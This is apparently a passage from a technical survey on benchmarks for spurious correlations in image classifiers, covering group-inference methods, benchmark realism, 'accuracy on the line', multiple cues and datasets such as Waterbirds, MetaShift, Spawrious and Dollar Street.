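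Another possible reason is how quickly the networks learn the spurious cue. SPARE and JTT infer the groups from what a network gets right early in training. They assume that the network relies almost entirely on the cue at that stage. If it learns the cue more slowly, it also uses core features early on, and the inferred groups are less accurate.

Joshi and colleagues tested this with SpuCoSun, in which the classes are types of scene and the cue is a generated object. In the fast version, each cue is a single kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the slow version, each cue can be any of three kinds, such as a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. SPARE ranked second of nine methods with the fast cue (66.3%) but seventh with the slow one (62.2%). Several methods were within two or three points of each other with the fast cue, so second place is uncertain. But SPARE went from two points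 ahead of group balancing to eight points behind it, although only the cue had changed.

Joshi and colleagues also write that group balancing beats GroupDRO on every dataset, but in their own scores GroupDRO leads by 0.8 points on CelebA. Group balancing leads by 2.4 to 4.4 points on the other four datasets. They suggest that GroupDRO's constantly changing weights make training harder, particularly with many groups. On SpuCoSun, GroupDRO gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size.

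The choice of benchmarks affects conclusions in newer papers too. In 2026, Yazdan Parast and colleagues tested HSFM on Waterbirds, CelebA, the shelf version of MetaShift, and Dominoes, where the cue is a handwritten digit below a picture of a car or truck. With a ResNet-50, HSFM beat DFR on both Waterbirds and MetaShift. Both methods learn from validation images that resemble the test images, so this ranking may not hold on benchmarks without such images. Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 comparison included one such benchmark, Spawrious's many-to-many Hard, whose validation images come from the training distribution. DFR scored 12 points below ERM on its worst group, although it beat ERM by 16 points on Waterbirds.

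### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners deal with the disagreement by calculating $K$ for their own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that does best on it. They tested this advice by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset, and compared the result with two simpler rules: use the method with the best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO), or over the valid ones only (resampling).

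The datasets include Colored MNIST, which has handwritten digits whose color is a misleading cue, and Dollar Street, which has photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region.

| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | Citybirds | Reweighting | 74.0% |
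| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.3% |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | | | 71.8% |

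Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, because the closest benchmark and the average over valid benchmarks both led to resampling. Three are wins by 0.1 to 0.4 points, too small to mean much. The largest win is 1.1 points on Waterbirds, but the closest benchmark there is Citybirds, which they made by giving the same kind of birds new backgrounds. A practitioner is unlikely to have a benchmark that similar to their own data.

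The largest difference was on MetaShift, where the rule chose LISA and scored almost eight points lower than resampling. The choice was close, since MetaShift's $K$ of 0.18 is 0.62 from Colored MNIST's and 0.65 from NICO++'s. Because of this loss, always resampling has a higher average score than choosing by $K$. The averages may have included the dataset being tested, which would give the simpler rules an unfair advantage, but the experiment still only weakly supports the advice.

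The rule also requires a practitioner to calculate $K$, which takes group labels and two networks trained on the new dataset. With those labels, they could instead try several methods and compare worst-group accuracy on their own validation images, which makes the rule less necessary.

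## Are whole scenes a more realistic test than pasted ones?

Whole scenes look more natural than pasted ones, but they are not more realistic in every respect. They also make it harder to tell why accuracy falls, because a photograph taken in another setting usually differs in more than its background.

### Three kinds of realism

A benchmark can be realistic in three ways, but few are realistic in all of them. Its pictures can look like ordinary photographs, its link between object and context can exist outside the benchmark, and its shift from training to test can resemble one that could occur when a classifier is in use.

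| Test | Natural-looking pictures? | Correlation found in the world? | Shift likely in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No, pasted birds | Yes, but at a chosen strength | Partly: birds do leave their usual habitat, but rarely half of them |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | No, pasted objects | Yes, from ImageNet | Rarely, since the backgrounds are random |
| MetaShift, indoors and outdoors | Yes | Yes, but at a chosen strength | Yes |
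| NICO++, main test | Yes | Context barely predicts the class | Yes, such as a first winter |
| Spawrious | Mostly | No, arbitrary pairs | Rarely, since every breed changes background |
| Spurious ImageNet | Yes | Yes, from ImageNet | Yes, such as an empty bird feeder |
| CounterAnimal | Yes | Yes, for most of the animals | Yes |

Waterbirds has unnatural pictures but a believable correlation, since ducks spend more time near water than sparrows do. Spawrious pictures look like photographs, but the correlations between bulldogs and jungles and between corgis and deserts have no real-world basis. Lynch and colleagues motivate the many-to-many design with an example of two groups of animals that live in different regions in summer and trade places in winter. A complete exchange like this is possible but would be unusual.

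Even the pictures in Spawrious are slightly idealized. Every prompt included "close up" and "cinematic lighting", so the dogs are probably larger in the frame and better lit than those in people's snapshots.

ImageNet-W adds a watermark to every picture. The watermark is a real cue that appears in ImageNet's pictures of cartons, but hardly anyone will encounter a collection in which every picture has one.

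### What else changes with the background

In a photograph, the light on an animal comes from the scene around it, its size fits its distance, and its feet touch the ground. A bird pasted onto a lake at dusk can be lit as if at midday and have no reflection in the water. Such flaws matter, since on ImageNet-9 the pasting probably lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy more than the misleading backgrounds did. Photographs avoid this problem, and they include combinations of cues that a researcher might not think to paste in.

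The advantage of composites is that a researcher can put the same bird on two backgrounds. If the classifier gets only one of the two pictures right, the background is the likely cause, because the bird's pose, size and species are the same in both. Another possible cause is the pasted edge, which may stand out more against one scene than the other.

Photographs offer no such control. Cats indoors are often asleep on a sofa a few feet from the camera, while cats outdoors may be far away or half hidden by grass. Suppose a classifier has these results:

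| | Share of indoor cats | Accuracy indoors | Share of outdoor cats | Accuracy outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and fully visible | 80% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| Small or partly hidden | 20% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| All cats | 100% | 91% | 100% | 76% |

Accuracy is 15 points lower outdoors, and it would be easy to blame the background for all of it. But each type of cat loses only 5 points outdoors. The other 10 points arise because more of the outdoor cats are hard to see. In general, if $\pi(s)$ is the share of type $s$ in a setting and $A(s)$ is the accuracy on it, the gap splits into two parts:

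$$\sum_s \pi_{\text{in}}(s)\left[A_{\text{in}}(s)-A_{\text{out}}(s)\right] \;+\; \sum_s \left[\pi_{\text{in}}(s)-\pi_{\text{out}}(s)\right]A_{\text{out}}(s).$$

The left part, 5 points here, is the effect of the setting on similar cats. The right part, 10 points, comes from having different cats in the two sets. Even the left part may include effects other than the background's, because light and pose can differ between cats of the same size.

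The kind of animal can change too. Toy dogs probably make up more of the dogs on sofas than of the dogs in fields, so a classifier that does badly on dogs outdoors may just be worse at large breeds. There is evidence of this problem in CounterAnimal. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut out its animals and put them on gray, more than half of the gap between easy and hard photographs remained.

One remedy is to compare photographs that match in everything but the setting. MetaShift makes this partly possible because it also has tags for color and for activities such as sitting and jumping. A researcher could compare sitting cats indoors with sitting cats outdoors. But each group in Liang and Zou's indoor and outdoor test has only 144 photographs. Dividing a group by two activities and two sizes would leave about 36 in each part, and an accuracy of 75% on 36 photographs has a standard error of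 about seven percentage points. Matching also can't correct for differences that nobody tagged.

Spawrious is a compromise between photographs and pasted scenes. The researchers filled its prompt template at random from four options for fur, three for pose and six for time of day, which give 72 combinations. The prompts for dogs in snow therefore specify much the same mix of poses as the prompts for dogs in the desert. The generator may still draw the dogs differently, for instance by burying their legs in the snow, but the design removes some of the confounding found in photographs.

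Composites are better for testing whether the background causes an error. Photographs give a better estimate of how much accuracy a classifier would lose in a new setting, but the score is weak evidence about the cause unless someone also edits or matches the pictures.

### Does MetaShift have a spurious correlation?

Lynch and colleagues object that MetaShift and NICO group photographs by setting without creating an explicit spurious correlation between setting and class. If they are right, a low score on either benchmark would show trouble with unfamiliar scenes rather than reliance on a misleading cue.

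The objection is wrong about MetaShift's indoor and outdoor test. Liang and Zou chose it because cats really are more often indoors and dogs outdoors, and they set the share of exceptions at 12%, 6% or 1%. If the two classes are the same size and have equal shares of exceptions, the normalized mutual information between class and setting is

$$1 + m\log_2 m + (1-m)\log_2(1-m),$$

where $m$ is the share of exceptions. That gives 0.47 at 12%, 0.67 at 6% and 0.92 at 1%. Waterbirds also has a value of 0.67, so the version with 6% exceptions has about as strong a correlation as Waterbirds.

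The objection fits the version in SubpopBench better, where the measure is only 0.13. If classes and settings were balanced, that value would mean that about 29% of the photographs were exceptions. The objection also fits the main test of NICO++, in which every class appears in every training context. However, researchers have built splits with misleading contexts from both NICO and NICO++. These collections can be used to build tests with or without a spurious correlation, so papers need to state which split they used.

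### When a shift exposes reliance on context

A useful test needs both a correlation in the training data and test data on which a network does worse if it relies on that correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks fail the second requirement. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well after the shift.

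A simple example gives the idea. Suppose that the object alone lets a network classify a share $c$ of the pictures correctly, and that the context suggests the right class in a share $p$ of training pictures and $q$ of test pictures. If the network follows the context on a random share $\lambda$ of pictures and the object on the rest, its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}} = (1-\lambda)c + \lambda p, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}} = (1-\lambda)c + \lambda q.$$

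Greater reliance on context lowers accuracy after the shift only if $q < c$. It is not enough for the correlation to become weaker. With $c$ = 80% and $p$ = 95%, the results are:

| Share of pictures on which the network follows the context | Before the shift | After, $q$ = 90% | After, $q$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 85% | 65% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 50% |

When the context still suggests the right class in 90% of test pictures, the network that relies on it most is the most accurate both before and after the shift. Across many such networks, higher accuracy before the shift would go with higher accuracy after it. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because the networks lie close to a rising line when the two accuracies are plotted against each other. When the context suggests the right class only half the time, the line slopes downward.

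A strong upward line therefore suggests that the shift may not put models that rely on context at a disadvantage. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the pattern disappears when their conditions hold. They also note that ERM often has the highest accuracy on popular benchmarks, which would be surprising if spurious correlations greatly reduced its accuracy there. They audited datasets from two collections, DomainBed (which includes PACS and Office-Home) and WILDS, and most showed the pattern.

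In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) provide closer evidence on MetaShift and Waterbirds. For each of six datasets, they trained 500 networks of different types and settings on data dominated by a majority group, typically 90% of the images, and tested them on equal numbers of majority and minority images. On MetaShift, Waterbirds and a version of CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs) with a planted correlation, the results followed a curve. They still did after the probit transformation, a rescaling of accuracy that other studies use to straighten such plots. On PACS, Office-Home and a version of CIFAR-10 without the correlation, the rescaled results followed a straight line.

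On the sets with spurious correlations, majority and minority accuracy rise together in one range, but in another, networks that do better on the majority do worse on the minority. Suppose one network beats another by 2 points on the majority but is 5 points worse on the minority. On data with the training proportions, 90% majority and 10% minority, its accuracy is 1.3 points higher (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5). On the balanced test, it is 1.5 points lower (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 5).

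Liang and colleagues also varied the correlation in CIFAR-10 without changing the number of images, the class sizes or the majority's share. Stronger correlations produced more curved results, which is good evidence that the correlation causes the curve. By this standard, both MetaShift and Waterbirds can expose reliance on context, though each does so better for some networks than for others.

For the other benchmarks, we have to reason from their design. Spawrious should pass easily because the background in the test pictures never suggests the right breed ($q$ = 0) and nearly always suggests a wrong one. The exception is one-to-one Medium, where the test corgis are in snow, a background that no breed has in that training set. The networks also had almost the same accuracy before the shift but very different accuracy after it, so there was no useful line relating the two. The main test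 of NICO++ probably fails as a test of spurious correlations because its contexts are of little use for predicting the class, but it can still be a good test of unfamiliar conditions such as snow or darkness.

### Why the line can mislead

The slope partly depends on which networks a researcher includes, so the absence of a downward slope doesn't prove that a benchmark is harmless. In the example above, the networks differed only in how much they followed the context. If they all followed it equally but differed in how well they recognized the object, accuracy before and after the shift would rise together even with $q$ = 50%.

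Whether a benchmark looks misspecified can also depend on its label noise and the length of training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested networks on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a misleading color. The spurious cue was always present, but accuracy before and after the shift rose together only when few training labels were wrong. When many were wrong, higher accuracy before the shift went with lower accuracy after it. Stopping training before the networks fitted the wrong labels made the two rise together again.

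A test set can also show an upward line overall but a downward one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method for finding such parts. On widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, some with more than half of the test examples, in which networks that were more accurate before the shift were less accurate after it. A search for reversals will find some by chance, so it matters that some of the subsets are large and that their pictures have recognizable things in common. The result suggests that researchers may be able to keep a benchmark with an upward line if they can identify the test pictures on which context does harm.

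Stanford HAI points out that averages over several datasets can hide failures in the same way. It advises researchers to prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, and to be wary of choosing models by tests that don't resemble the intended use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events outside the researchers' control, such as a pandemic, that change the data. These shifts are real, but such an event may change many things at once and make the cause of an error as hard to identify as it is in photographs.

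### More than one misleading cue

Most of these benchmarks record one attribute per picture, but a real scene contains many cues. A photo of a dog outdoors may also show grass, daylight and a leash. If a training method stops the network from using the grass as a cue, the network can rely more on the leash.

UrbanCars tests for this with composite images, which Li and colleagues made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars. Urban cars usually appear with city scenes and objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars with country roads and animals such as cows. Because the background and the second object are both labelled, the researchers could measure how much accuracy drops when only the background, only the second object, or both are unusual. With labels for the background alone, GroupDRO reduced the drop on unusual backgrounds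 but increased the drop on unusual objects by even more.

A benchmark that labeled only the background would have missed most of this harm. If 95% of its test pictures had the usual second object, the extra 15.6-point loss on unusual objects would affect only the other 5% and lower average accuracy by about 0.8 points. The 10-point improvement on unusual backgrounds would be obvious, so GroupDRO would look like a clear success. Worst-group accuracy based on the background label would not reveal much more of the harm, because each group would mix pictures with usual and unusual objects.

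Labeling both cues solves the problem only if the researcher reports results for each cue separately. The worst group in UrbanCars normally has both an unusual background and an unusual object, so the researcher can't tell from its score alone which cue the network now depends on.

UrbanCars looks the least natural of the tests discussed here because each picture has two pasted items, but it is more realistic than Waterbirds because it has more than one cue. MetaShift could support a similar test with photographs, since its source pictures have tags for many objects. Finding enough photographs of every combination would be difficult, because two classes and two cues with two values each give eight groups, and each further cue doubles the number.

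### Real gaps with other causes

Some differences in accuracy between groups have little to do with spurious correlations. Dollar Street is an example. Earlier studies found that image classifiers do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, but when Bell and colleagues turned the collection into a task with 42 kinds of object, they found a low $K$, their measure of how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty. They show the value only in a chart, but it must be below about −0.15, because it is closer to the value for NICO++ (−0.47) than to the one for MetaShift (0.18).

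Bell and colleagues conclude that other factors may contribute to the gap, and question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce Western bias. One plausible factor is that the objects differ. A stove may be a gas range in one home and an open fire in another, and ignoring the kitchen will not help a network recognize an open fire if it has seen few of them. The three training methods that Bell and colleagues compared on Dollar Street scored within 0.6 points of each other on the worst group, which fits this explanation.

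The evidence is inconclusive because $K$ can also be low when reweighting works badly, as it probably does on NICO++. But Dollar Street illustrates that a dataset with natural photographs and a real gap does not necessarily test spurious correlations.

### Context as evidence

Context often helps classification. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that people use it too, and that a spurious feature is not always harmful. A small gray shape on a sofa is more likely to be a cat than a squirrel, so a classifier that ignored the sofa would make more mistakes in most homes.

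In the earlier example with $q$ = 90%, a network that follows the context has an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 80% for one that relies on the object alone. But the context-based network gets every exception wrong, while the object-based network gets 80% of them right and so has the higher worst-group accuracy. A better classifier would combine both kinds of evidence and rely on context mainly when the object is unclear. Worst-group accuracy would not reflect the resulting gains on ordinary pictures.

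Whether a cue is spurious depends on where people will use the classifier. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that some researchers call a correlation spurious if it fails on the test set, while others require it to fail under naturally occurring shifts. Spawrious's link between bulldogs and jungles is spurious by the first definition, but the second hardly applies because the link never existed outside the benchmark.

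The harm from misclassifying the exceptions also matters. Stanford HAI describes a classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the condition, so it is a real and reliable sign of a collapsed lung in old hospital records. Patients who still need a diagnosis don't have the tube, so a classifier that relies on it could miss them even if its average accuracy on the records is high.
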